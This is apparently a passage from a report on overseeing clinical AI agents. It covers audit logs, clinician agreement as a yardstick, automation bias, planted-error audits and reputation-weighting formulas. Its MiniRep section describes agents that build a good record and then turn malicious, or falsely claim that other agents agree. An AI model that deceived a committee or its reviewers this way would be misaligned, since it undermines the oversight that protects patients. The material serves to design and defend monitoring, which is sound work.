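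The replay works less well for an agent that interviews patients. If the new version would have asked about dizziness and the old one didn't, the stored conversation doesn't contain the answer. Local adjustment is another complication. All four health systems in the sepsis study tuned the new Epic model to their own past patients before using it, so they were in effect running four slightly different models under one version number.

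### What agents add to monitoring

A sepsis model affects patients only through the people who respond to its alerts, whereas an agent can change the record or the treatment directly and later make a decision based on the result. Liu and Liu call this "causal coupling" and note that even one summary saved to a patient's record may influence later clinicians and agents.

Suppose the renewal agent misreads an old kidney test in January and writes "kidney function stable" in the patient's record. In April it reads its own note and renews the prescription again. A physician who checks only the April decision against the record would probably approve it, because the note supports the renewal. To find the error, the physician would have to check the note against the original test.

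Logs therefore have to connect each decision to the earlier actions that led to it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording the software's inputs, outputs, internal states and errors on a common clock, in searchable form, so that people can reconstruct what it did. The renewal agent's log would need to include the software version, which documents the agent opened, what it wrote, and who or what used that text later. It also has to cover omissions. If the agent should have ordered a blood test by day 30 and didn't, there may be no action to find in the log. The ledger of outstanding duties that Liu and Liu propose would catch the omission, and they want it to be kept when the agent is updated or replaced.

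As with sepsis alerts, an agent's measured error rate depends on the unit being scored. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a course of care takes 20 steps, about 18 percent of courses will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming errors are independent. Agents can also complete their tasks but do them poorly. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark on which agents completed 93 to 100 percent of their tasks, while the quality of their triage ranged from 32 to 88 percent.

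Reviewers should therefore sample whole courses of care as well as single actions, although whole courses take longer to review. If a physician needs ten minutes to check one renewal and an hour to reconstruct a year of an agent's work with one patient, full reconstructions cover only a sixth as many cases in the same time. A clinic would probably do best to check single actions routinely and reserve full reconstructions for a small random sample of patients and for any patient who was harmed.

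### When hospitals restricted or replaced a system

Few published accounts state both what prompted a hospital to change its use of a clinical AI system and how long the response took. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. It did not first establish that the alerts had become less accurate.

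An automatic trigger might not have paused the alerts much sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, 9 percent of patients triggered alerts in the week of the first COVID-19 case, 11 percent in the next week, 15 percent in the third and 21 percent in the fourth. A rule that paused the alerts once the weekly figure had risen by 50 percent would have taken effect at the end of the third week, only days before Michigan's pause. The nurses noticed the increase because they received the alerts. They would have had much more trouble noticing that the model had begun to miss patients.

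The response to poor accuracy was far slower. Epic released the original model in 2018, the Michigan evaluation appeared in June 2021, and the improved version followed in 2022. All four health systems in the later study used the original for alerts until they switched. Michigan had paused its alerts in 2020, so it apparently resumed them later. Its data on the new version begin in November 2024, immediately after that version went live there, so the university was still using the original more than three years after its own researchers published an area under the curve of 0.63 for that model. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

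There may have been good reasons to wait. An alert that a nurse can ignore is less dangerous than an agent that prescribes, and a hospital may prefer a weak warning to none while it prepares a replacement. But the delay shows that a convincing published result doesn't lead a hospital to withdraw a system's authority unless someone has the duty to act on it. The scarcity of other examples is hard to interpret, because hospitals may switch off many systems without publishing anything.

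### How many hospitals monitor at all

In 2024, 58.1 percent of hospitals in a national American survey said they evaluated and monitored their models after implementation, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The figure appears to cover only hospitals that had adopted machine learning. The share that had evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 62.6 percent in 2023 to 70.7 percent in 2024, and the share that had checked for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 percent.

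The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and a "yes" can mean very different amounts of monitoring. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, most institutions monitored their systems by ad hoc methods. One informatics leader recalled that nobody had been monitoring anything about five years earlier, and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that set up a team to build and deploy algorithms in 2019 but didn't begin monitoring them seriously until spring 2024.

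The surveys may also provide the least information about generative AI, the software on which agents run. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes survey questions about local evaluation of predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that by 2025 more hospitals were using generative AI than predictive AI.

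Cost explains much of this. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding to monitor AI comprehensively, especially for outcomes such as deaths and readmissions. It describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. Dividing the work this way is sensible with five models but would be a heavy burden with fifty. There are also few tools for monitoring AI across a whole hospital, according to Salwei, Davis and colleagues, who are designing one at Vanderbilt (*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, 2025).

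*Large language models require a new form of oversight* suggests reducing the work by monitoring a language model's general capabilities instead of each task separately, with individual monitoring only for the riskiest uses. A hospital could then check once how well a model summarises records, even if a dozen departments use it for that. This would save work, but a prescribing agent would almost certainly still need individual monitoring, because good summaries are weak evidence of good prescribing decisions.

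*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, accepts yearly reassessment as the minimum for ordinary tools. But it requires robust continuous monitoring before a hospital deploys any AI that works autonomously, and many hospitals would have to build that monitoring first.

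## How far clinicians' review can serve as the yardstick

Because patient outcomes often come late or are hard to interpret, most staged schemes score an agent by whether clinicians agree with it. Utah requires 95 percent agreement before Nolla's acne agent can leave advance review, and physicians endorsed 91 percent of the renewals that Doctronic's agent recommended. These figures depend on the reviewers, who often disagree with one another and may go along with an answer they have already seen.

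### A triage agent and six reviewers

AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors chronically ill patients at home, compared its triage agent, Sentinel, with six of its own clinicians (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026, *From Days to Minutes*). The comparison used 500 past readings from 340 patients' blood-pressure cuffs, pulse oximeters and scales. Sentinel looked up each patient's history and graded the reading as an emergency (contact the patient within 60 minutes), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners used the same four grades. Each reading went to three of the six, who graded it without seeing the agent's grade or one another's.

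On average, two reviewers gave a reading the same grade 59.7 percent of the time. The agent matched individual reviewers 62.1 percent of the time, so it agreed with the clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other. All three reviewers chose the same grade for 214 of the 500 readings, and they chose three different grades for 33. Each reviewer graded 250 readings. One called about 2 of them emergencies (0.8 percent), and another called about 40 emergencies (16 percent). These two reviewers graded overlapping but different sets of readings, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

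The reviewers also disagreed with themselves. When they regraded 20 of their readings, they gave the same grade 75.8 percent of the time on average, and one physician did so for only 11 of the 20. They worked from a prepared summary, and their median times were 7 to 28 seconds per reading, so more careful reviewers might have been more consistent.

Judged by the clinicians' majority vote, the agent caught 23 of 24 emergencies, but it also called 33 other readings emergencies. Kim and colleagues then scored each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading. By that standard, the clinicians caught 24 of 40 emergencies and the agent caught 39. But this comparison leaves out every reading on which the other two disagreed, 36 to 46 percent of each clinician's readings. It also ignores false alarms, so it favours an agent that calls emergencies freely.

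The company funded the study, all six reviewers are co-authors, and nobody measured patient outcomes. The study is therefore better evidence of how much clinicians disagree than of whether the agent is safe.

### What 95 percent agreement means when clinicians differ

If AnsibleHealth required 95 percent agreement on its four grades, none of its reviewers would pass. The two who agreed most often gave the same grade on 69.1 percent of readings. Even an exact copy of one reviewer would probably fail if that reviewer checked its work.

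A looser definition of agreement gives a much higher figure for the same grades. The agent and the reviewers agreed 83.5 percent of the time on whether a reading needed action within a day, and their grades were within one level of each other 94.5 percent of the time. A clinician who sees the agent's grade and approves anything reasonable may be applying something close to the within-one-level definition. The same agent could score 62 percent or almost 95 percent depending on whether the clinician is asked "What would you do?" or "Is this acceptable?", so an advancement criterion should specify the question.

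High agreement can also come from easy cases. Suppose physicians would approve 95 of every 100 renewal requests and refer the other five. An agent that renewed everything without opening any records would agree with them 95 percent of the time. An agent that referred a random 5 percent of requests would agree 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this kind of agreement:

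kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When observed agreement is 95 percent and agreement expected by chance is 90.5 percent, kappa is 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A simpler safeguard is to report separately how the agent handled the requests that physicians would have referred. The agent that renewed every request would score zero out of five on those.

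### Choosing a panel or a patient outcome

A panel reduces the effect of any one clinician's mistakes, but it may have to be large. If each physician makes the right renew-or-refer decision 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a perfect agent would agree with a single physician in 80 percent of cases and with the majority of three in 89.6 percent (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). It would agree with the majority of five in 94.2 percent of cases and with the majority of seven in 96.7 percent. A perfect agent would therefore tend to miss a 95 percent agreement criterion unless the panel had at least seven members.

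If each physician is right 95 percent of the time, a panel of three is enough, because its majority is right in 99.3 percent of cases. A clinic should therefore measure how often its physicians agree before it chooses the panel size or the pass mark. Physicians who trained together may make the same mistakes, and a larger panel won't remove those.

A panel of clinicians is a better reference standard than patient outcomes for judging whether a decision was reasonable given the information available at the time. Renewing lisinopril for a patient who is overdue for a kidney test is a poor decision even if the patient stays well. Serious harm from such renewals is also too rare to be a useful measure of an agent's performance over a few hundred cases.

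Patient outcomes are a better yardstick than clinicians' review when clinicians can't agree on the right answer and the outcome is known soon. In triage, a clinic could check how many patients with readings graded "not an issue" needed hospital care within a few days. That would test the grades in a way that more opinions could not. As with sepsis alerts, though, a correct warning may prevent the outcome it predicted and then look wrong. Kim and colleagues considered this kind of follow-up infeasible with past readings and plan a prospective study.

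### Physicians given wrong advice

Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to regrade the 17 readings that the agent had graded at least two levels higher than the majority had. These physicians could see the agent's full reasoning. One agreed with the original majority in two cases and the other in one, but after discussion they agreed with it in none. The original majority had called nine of the 17 "not an issue", but neither physician gave that grade to any of them.

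The agent may have detected dangers that hurried reviewers missed, or its written reasoning may have persuaded the two physicians. The study design can't distinguish between these explanations. Kim and colleagues also report no such review of the 38 readings the agent graded *below* the majority, where its errors would have been more dangerous.

Randomised trials show that wrong advice can mislead physicians. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of automation bias among physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The 44 participants diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted the advice, according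 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained errors, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. But the comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap may be help that the other group didn't get. The trial doesn't show how either group would have scored without advice.

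Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. A hospital would tolerate far fewer errors than this, so these figures show how readers respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often wrong suggestions would harm patients.

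Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

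Physicians may keep trusting a faulty AI even when they can see the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or poorly responsive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians learned each patient's result immediately, but they still gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly responsive and judged it more effective for them. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise it. They had only the labels and results to go on, much less information than in practice, but the experiments weaken the hope that reviewers will learn an agent's faults just by working with it.

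Other studies found less deference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice in a study of nearly 800 people using an AI dermatology tool. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Pathologists can check a suggestion against the slide, which may explain part of the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If so, physicians should catch a renewal agent's misreading of a kidney test more often than its failure to ask the patient a question.

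Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that specialists' notes were practically indistinguishable whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis didn't cover what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

### How deference inflates the agreement rate

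An agreement rate depends on the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong (e), the share of wrong decisions that reviewers accept (a), and the share of correct decisions that they reject (c).

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − c) + e × a

Suppose the renewal agent is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers accept all its correct decisions. If they catch every error, the agreement rate is 90 percent. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gave up roughly 35 percent of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and 65 percent when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. If reviewers accepted the agent's errors at those rates, the agreement rate would be 93.5 percent and 96.5 percent, respectively. At the higher rate, the agent would meet a 95 percent agreement criterion with twice the errors that the criterion appears to allow.

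A better agent could fail a test based on reviewers' agreement. If it is wrong in only 2 percent of cases but its explanations are poor, reviewers might reject 5 percent of its correct decisions and accept 35 percent of its wrong ones. Reviewers would then agree with it in 93.8 percent of cases. A company that wanted to raise this rate might find it easier to improve the agent's explanations than its decisions.

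A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because it narrows the margin around the measured agreement rate but leaves the rate itself too high.

### Blinded review and planted errors

In blinded review, the physician decides whether to renew before seeing the agent's decision. The study that Columbia DBMI describes supports this order, because even physicians became more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The physician's first decision has to be the one used for scoring, because physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered before seeing the AI's output, and many abandoned correct answers after seeing it.

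Blinded review takes longer than checking a draft, so the clinic might use it for a random 10 percent of cases. At 40 renewals a working day, it would collect 250 blinded decisions in about 12 weeks. The agent's score would probably drop, partly because independent physicians often disagree. A second physician should therefore decide the same cases blind. If the two physicians agree on 92 percent of cases and the agent's decisions match theirs on 91 percent, the agent matches a physician about as often as another physician does. All three could still make the same mistake, so a panel should examine some of the cases where they agree as well as those where they differ.

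Planted errors measure the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch when they work as usual. The clinic inserts drafts that it knows are wrong and counts the rejections. Suppose reviewers reject 26 of 40 planted errors, or 65 percent, and find 30 genuine errors in 1,000 renewals during the same period. The best estimate of the total number of genuine errors is then 30/0.65, or about 46, which means reviewers missed about 16. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 50 to 78 percent, which puts the total between about 38 and 61 before allowing for chance variation in the 30 errors found.

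The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If the clinic planted only wrong drafts that cite no sources, its reviewers might catch nine in ten, as Chanda and colleagues' physicians did, and still miss most of the well-cited errors. The software must also block a planted renewal after a reviewer approves it, so that the order never reaches a pharmacy. This is fairly simple under advance review, but under retrospective review the clinic would have to use invented patients, because the agent's real decisions have already taken effect.

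A clinic can also try to help reviewers catch more errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true difference could be as small as 1.4 points. The traffic light is promising as a safeguard, but it makes physicians' review harder to use as a yardstick because they might defer to the light too. If all the models shared an error, a green light could make the reviewer even less likely to notice it.

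### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors after years of working with AI. Harvey (2025), in *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, reports on a colonoscopy study in which experienced doctors became worse at finding colon cancer without AI after using it to help them. AI may not have caused the decline, because the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Spotting a growth on live video is also very different from checking a prescription against a record, so the result is only a warning for renewals.

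Some physicians already expect AI use to cause a loss of skill. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of preliminary interviews in which most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, but deskilling emerged as a risk. The paper cites a review that describes deskilling as a long-term risk because clinicians who rely on AI have fewer chances to practise.

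If reviewers get worse at catching the agent's errors, the agreement rate would conceal the decline. Suppose the renewal agent's error rate stays at 5 percent, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the first year but 50 percent in the third. The agreement rate rises from 96 to 97.5 percent, while the share of patients who receive a wrong renewal rises from 1 to 2.5 percent. A clinic looking only at agreement might decide to give the agent more authority. Regular blinded cases would give physicians some practice, and planted errors would reveal the decline.

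### What clinicians say they need

In interviews, clinicians mainly ask to see where an answer came from. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians are often sceptical because they cannot see how a language model gathered the evidence for its diagnosis, and that they are unlikely to adopt its conclusions in high-risk situations without a transparent justification.

Clinicians' requests about agents also concern staffing and responsibility. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 physicians and nurses in Germany. The interviewees expected less routine administration and better coordination, but also more work monitoring the agent and handling exceptions. They distinguished delegating an action from delegating responsibility for it, and said that meaningful control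 depends on how an organisation arranges the work. The interviewees were volunteers, and their answers were mostly expectations.

A hospital should take these requests seriously. A physician responsible for an agent's renewals needs enough time to check them and the power to stop them. But meeting the requests doesn't make the agent reliable. In Chanda and colleagues' study, visible sources, which clinicians want, made wrong answers harder to resist. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy even when the software added visual explanations.

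Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study rated the meaningless labels 3.65 out of 5 for reliability on average. According to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, the labels influenced most of them regardless of their views on the AI's reliability or on AI in general. A survey showing that 90 percent of a clinic's physicians trust its renewal agent would help predict whether they will accept it, but should not count towards an advancement criterion. The clinic also cannot assume that sceptical physicians will be the ones who catch the agent's errors.

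### What overrides reveal

A high override rate, the share of an agent's outputs that clinicians reject, looks like evidence that the agent performs poorly. Kim and colleagues cite override rates of 37.9 to 59.6 percent for alerts from remote monitoring and decision-support software. Clinicians may have been right to reject many of those alerts, since simple threshold rules flag many readings that need no action. In Kim and colleagues' own study, a fixed-threshold system marked 250 of 467 readings as urgent, but only 104 needed action within a day according to the clinicians' majority judgment.

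But clinicians also reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about 75 percent of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", in which people override an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate. It also reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

Chanda and colleagues' figures show how often the AI was right when physicians refused its answer. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the physicians did not adopt the AI's answer in 61 of them. In another 48 the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31. About two-thirds of these 92 refusals rejected a correct answer, so treating every refusal as an AI error would have been wrong more often than right. The count leaves out cases in which both were wrong, and the proportion would be lower with a less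 accurate AI.

To separate an agent's errors from its reviewers' habits, a clinic can send samples of both the overridden and the accepted cases to a panel that doesn't know which are which. Suppose physicians override 100 of 1,000 renewals. The panel reads 50 of each kind and finds that the agent was wrong in 10 of the overridden cases and one of the accepted cases. This implies about 20 errors among the 100 overrides and 18 among the 900 accepted renewals. The agent's error rate is about 3.8 percent, well below the 10 percent override rate, and the physicians accepted almost half of its errors. The estimate for accepted cases rests on a single error, so the clinic would need a larger sample of them before it changed the agent's authority.

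The clinic can also assign cases to reviewers at random. If one physician overrides 3 percent and another 15 percent over several hundred similar cases, the difference comes mostly from the physicians. A change in the override rate over time is harder to interpret, because a drop from 10 to 4 percent could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped looking closely. If they still catch the same share of planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If they now catch half as many, the clinic should leave the agent's authority unchanged and fix the review.

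## Methods for weighting agents by past performance

The software that runs a committee of agents can adjust their weights after every case. Developers can choose from several formulas for doing this. Given the same record of past performance, one formula gives the best agent enough weight to decide every case, while another allows two weaker agents to outvote it.

### Log-odds weights

Suppose the first agent on the clinic's three-member committee is right in 90 percent of cases and the other two in 70 percent each, and their errors are independent. A simple majority is then right in 86.8 percent of cases: all three agents are right in 44.1 percent, only the first and one other in 37.8 percent, and only the two weaker agents in 4.9 percent. The clinic would do better to follow the first agent alone.

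Log-odds weighting produces that result automatically. An agent with accuracy p gets the weight:

w = ln[p/(1 − p)]

The first agent has a weight of 2.20, and the other two have 0.85 each. Their combined weight is 1.69, so they can't outvote the first agent. The committee therefore always follows the first agent and is right 90 percent of the time. If each of the other two were right more than 75 percent of the time, their combined weight would exceed 2.20, and they would outvote the first agent whenever they agreed with each other.

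The formula works because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the first agent votes to renew and the other two vote to refer. The chance of this split is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if renewal is right and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if referral is right. Renewal is therefore the better choice, though it is right only 62 percent of the time.

Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this rule is optimal if the agents' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013). Under these assumptions, the chance of a wrong decision falls roughly exponentially as the sum of (p − 0.5) × w across the committee grows. An agent at 90 percent adds 0.88 to that sum and one at 70 percent adds 0.17, so one agent at 90 percent adds about as much as five at 70 percent. The rule also assumes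 two possible answers, as does the proof in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), so it suits a renew-or-refer decision better than a choice among seven diagnoses.

The clinic can adjust the rule when the two answers are not equally likely. If 95 percent of requests should be renewed, it can add ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the renewal side, and the committee will then renew unless all three agents vote to refer. This minimises the number of errors, but it counts a needless referral as equally bad as a wrong renewal. A clinic that considers a wrong renewal 19 times worse would subtract the same 2.94 and return to the original rule.

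A harder problem is that nobody knows the agents' true accuracy. If the first agent has been right in 90 of 100 scored cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 94 percent and its correct weight from 1.6 to 2.8, so the clinic can't be sure that it should outvote the other two. An agent that has been right in 20 of 20 cases gets an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight p − 0.5, which stays finite. But this gives the three agents weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first can only tie with the other two combined.

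The result also depends on who judges the agents. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with that expert. If a physician who is right 90 percent of the time scored the agents this way, a perfect agent would get a weight of 2.20, while an agent that copied all the physician's decisions, including the mistakes, would get an infinite weight.

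### When agents share their errors

Suppose the clinic adds two more agents that are each right 70 percent of the time. If all errors are independent, the five-member committee with log-odds weights is right in 91.7 percent of cases. But if the four weaker agents run on the same language model and always give the same answer, their combined weight of 3.39 exceeds the first agent's 2.20 in every disagreement, and the committee is right only 70 percent of the time. Each agent's record looks the same in both situations, so the clinic has to compare the agents' errors to discover the problem.

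Real language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one public leaderboard and 60 percent on another. These rates were at least about double the baselines. Pairs of more accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, which is a problem for any method that gives accurate agents more weight.

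*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one. Neither test was clinical, and the size of these effects may differ for prescribing.

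### Multiplicative weights

Log-odds weights need a record to start from. A clinic without one can give every agent the same weight and multiply that weight by a fixed penalty after each error:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η)

With η = 0.5, each error halves the agent's weight, so three errors leave it with one eighth of its original weight. Berend and Kontorovich trace this "weighted majority" approach to Littlestone and Warmuth, and note that its setting is more adversarial than their own. The method doesn't assume that errors are independent or that an agent's accuracy stays the same.

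It nevertheless comes with a guarantee. Whenever the committee is wrong, agents with at least half the total weight voted for the wrong answer. Halving their weights reduces the total by at least a quarter. Meanwhile, the best agent's weight falls only when that agent is wrong, and it can never exceed the total. It follows that, for n agents:

committee's errors ≤ 2.41 × (best agent's errors + log₂ n)

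If the best of three agents makes 20 errors, the committee makes at most 52.

A version that picks one agent at random to follow in each case, with probabilities proportional to the weights, has a tighter guarantee. With a suitable penalty, its expected number of errors over T cases with n agents exceeds the best agent's by at most √(T × ln(n)/2). This excess, called "regret", is at most 74 errors for three agents and 10,000 cases. As a share of all cases, it shrinks towards zero as T grows.

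This guarantee is weaker than a patient might reasonably expect, because it only limits how many more errors the committee makes than the best agent. If the best agent is wrong in 500 of those 10,000 cases, the committee can be wrong in 574 and still meet the guarantee. If all three agents overlook the same drug interaction, the regret is zero but the patient is still harmed. The limit also applies only to the total, so the excess errors could all affect patients with kidney disease. The method requires the right answer after each case, which clinics often can't provide.

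Halving an agent's weight after each error also penalizes it severely over a long record. If one agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and another makes 60, the first ends up with 1,024 times the weight of the second, although the difference in errors could easily be due to chance. Their log-odds weights would be 2.94 and 2.75. An agent that improves can also take a long time to recover. If it has made 20 more errors than an agent with a 5 percent error rate, it would need about 400 flawless cases after a repair to catch up.

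### Moving averages and Beta reputation

A moving average recovers faster because it forgets. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, use this version as one of their comparison methods:

new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × latest result

If each result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, three errors in a row lower an agent's score from 0.90 to 0.55, and seven correct answers bring it back to 0.86. Such rapid changes make sense if recent cases are the best guide to the next one, for example after a software update. But the score of an agent that is always 90 percent accurate will typically vary by almost 0.09 in either direction. The effect of a dangerous error also fades as quickly as that of a trivial one. After 30 more cases, which the renewal agent handles in less than a day, an error lowers the score by only about 0.001. A coefficient below 0.15 would make the score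 steadier but slower to reflect a decline.

The Beta reputation score keeps every case. It starts each agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

score = (right answers + 1)/(all answers + 2)

An agent that has been right in 18 of 20 cases scores 19/22 = 0.864, and one that has been right in 180 of 200 scores 181/202 = 0.896. Both have been right 90 percent of the time, but the agent with the longer record has a score further from the starting value of 0.5. The score also keeps log-odds weights finite, so an agent that has been right in 20 of 20 cases scores 21/22 and gets a weight of 3.04.

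The Beta score's weakness is that it assumes accuracy doesn't change. If the agent with 200 cases gives 20 wrong answers in a row, its Beta score falls only to 0.815, while a moving average that started at 0.90 would fall to 0.03. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) reduces the weight of old evidence by shrinking the counts of both correct and wrong answers while an agent is inactive. At the decay rate in Johnson's simulation, an agent that returned after 100 idle rounds would still score 0.896, but 20 errors in a row would then lower its score to about 0.71.

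### EigenTrust and a comparison of the formulas

EigenTrust, which comes from file-sharing networks, is based on participants' ratings of one another. It gives more weight to ratings from participants that are themselves trusted, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle:

w = 0.85 × Cᵀw + 0.15 × p

Here w is the list of trust scores, C is a table of how much each participant trusts each of the others, and p is a starting distribution, which can favour participants that administrators have endorsed. Without endorsed participants, the members of a group can all raise their scores by rating each other highly.

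Zhang, Liu and colleagues had no ratings between agents, so they gave every row of C the same feedback. With identical rows, repeating the calculation doesn't change the scores. Each agent's score is based on its right answers minus its wrong ones, plus a small share that is the same for every agent. Their experiments therefore don't test the repeated calculation, which is EigenTrust's distinctive feature.

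The table shows each formula applied to the clinic's three agents after 100 cases, of which they got 90, 70 and 70 right. The last column is calculated assuming that their errors are independent and their true accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70%.

| Formula | Weights | Who prevails when the first agent disagrees with the other two | Committee accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1, 1, 1 | The other two | 86.8% |
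| Log-odds | 2.20, 0.85, 0.85 | The first | 90% |
| Multiplicative, halving | The first has about a million times the weight of each other agent | The first | 90% |
| Moving average | About 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | The other two | 86.8% |
| Beta reputation | 0.89, 0.70, 0.70 | The other two | 86.8% |
| EigenTrust, as adapted for MiniRep | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | The other two | 86.8% |

A Beta score estimates an agent's accuracy well but is a poor weight, because using it as one makes no difference in this committee. A clinic could instead estimate accuracy with the Beta formula and use the log-odds of that estimate as the weight.

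### MiniRep

All these formulas are vulnerable to an agent that builds up a good record and then starts giving wrong answers. In September 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University described MiniRep, which addresses this weakness. They have attackers in mind, but a faulty update to a trusted agent could have the same effect in a clinic.

The system therefore examines each answer before it counts the votes. It scores quality by combining the answer's agreement with the other answers and an assessment by a small language model trained to recognise correct ones. A second small model checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the other agents agree. An agent loses about 45 percent of its weight if its answer's quality is 0.2 below the median, and practically all of it if the answer is flagged. A flag also restricts the agent for at least the next three tasks. The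 agent's record of suspicious behaviour fades faster after a run of good answers.

MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that use the same model. The total weight of a group of m agents can't exceed the largest member's weight multiplied by 1 + 0.15(√m − 1), so three equally weighted agents count as 1.11 agents. In the five-member committee above, this rule would cut the four copies' combined weight from 3.39 to 0.97 and raise the committee's accuracy from 70 percent back to 90 percent. But the rule only works if the clinic knows which agents share a model, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found unexpected similarities between some different models.

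The experiments used ten agents, up to three of them malicious, on 100 tasks in each of emotion labelling, competition mathematics and programming. Combining seven kinds of attack with different sets of agents gave 112 attack conditions per subject.

| Average score | Equal votes | Beta reputation | EigenTrust, as adapted | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no attack | 59.3% | 55.3% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
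| Mathematics, under attack | 43.8% | 54.4% | 42.0% | 62.0% |
| Programming, no attack | 79.5% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 77.8% |
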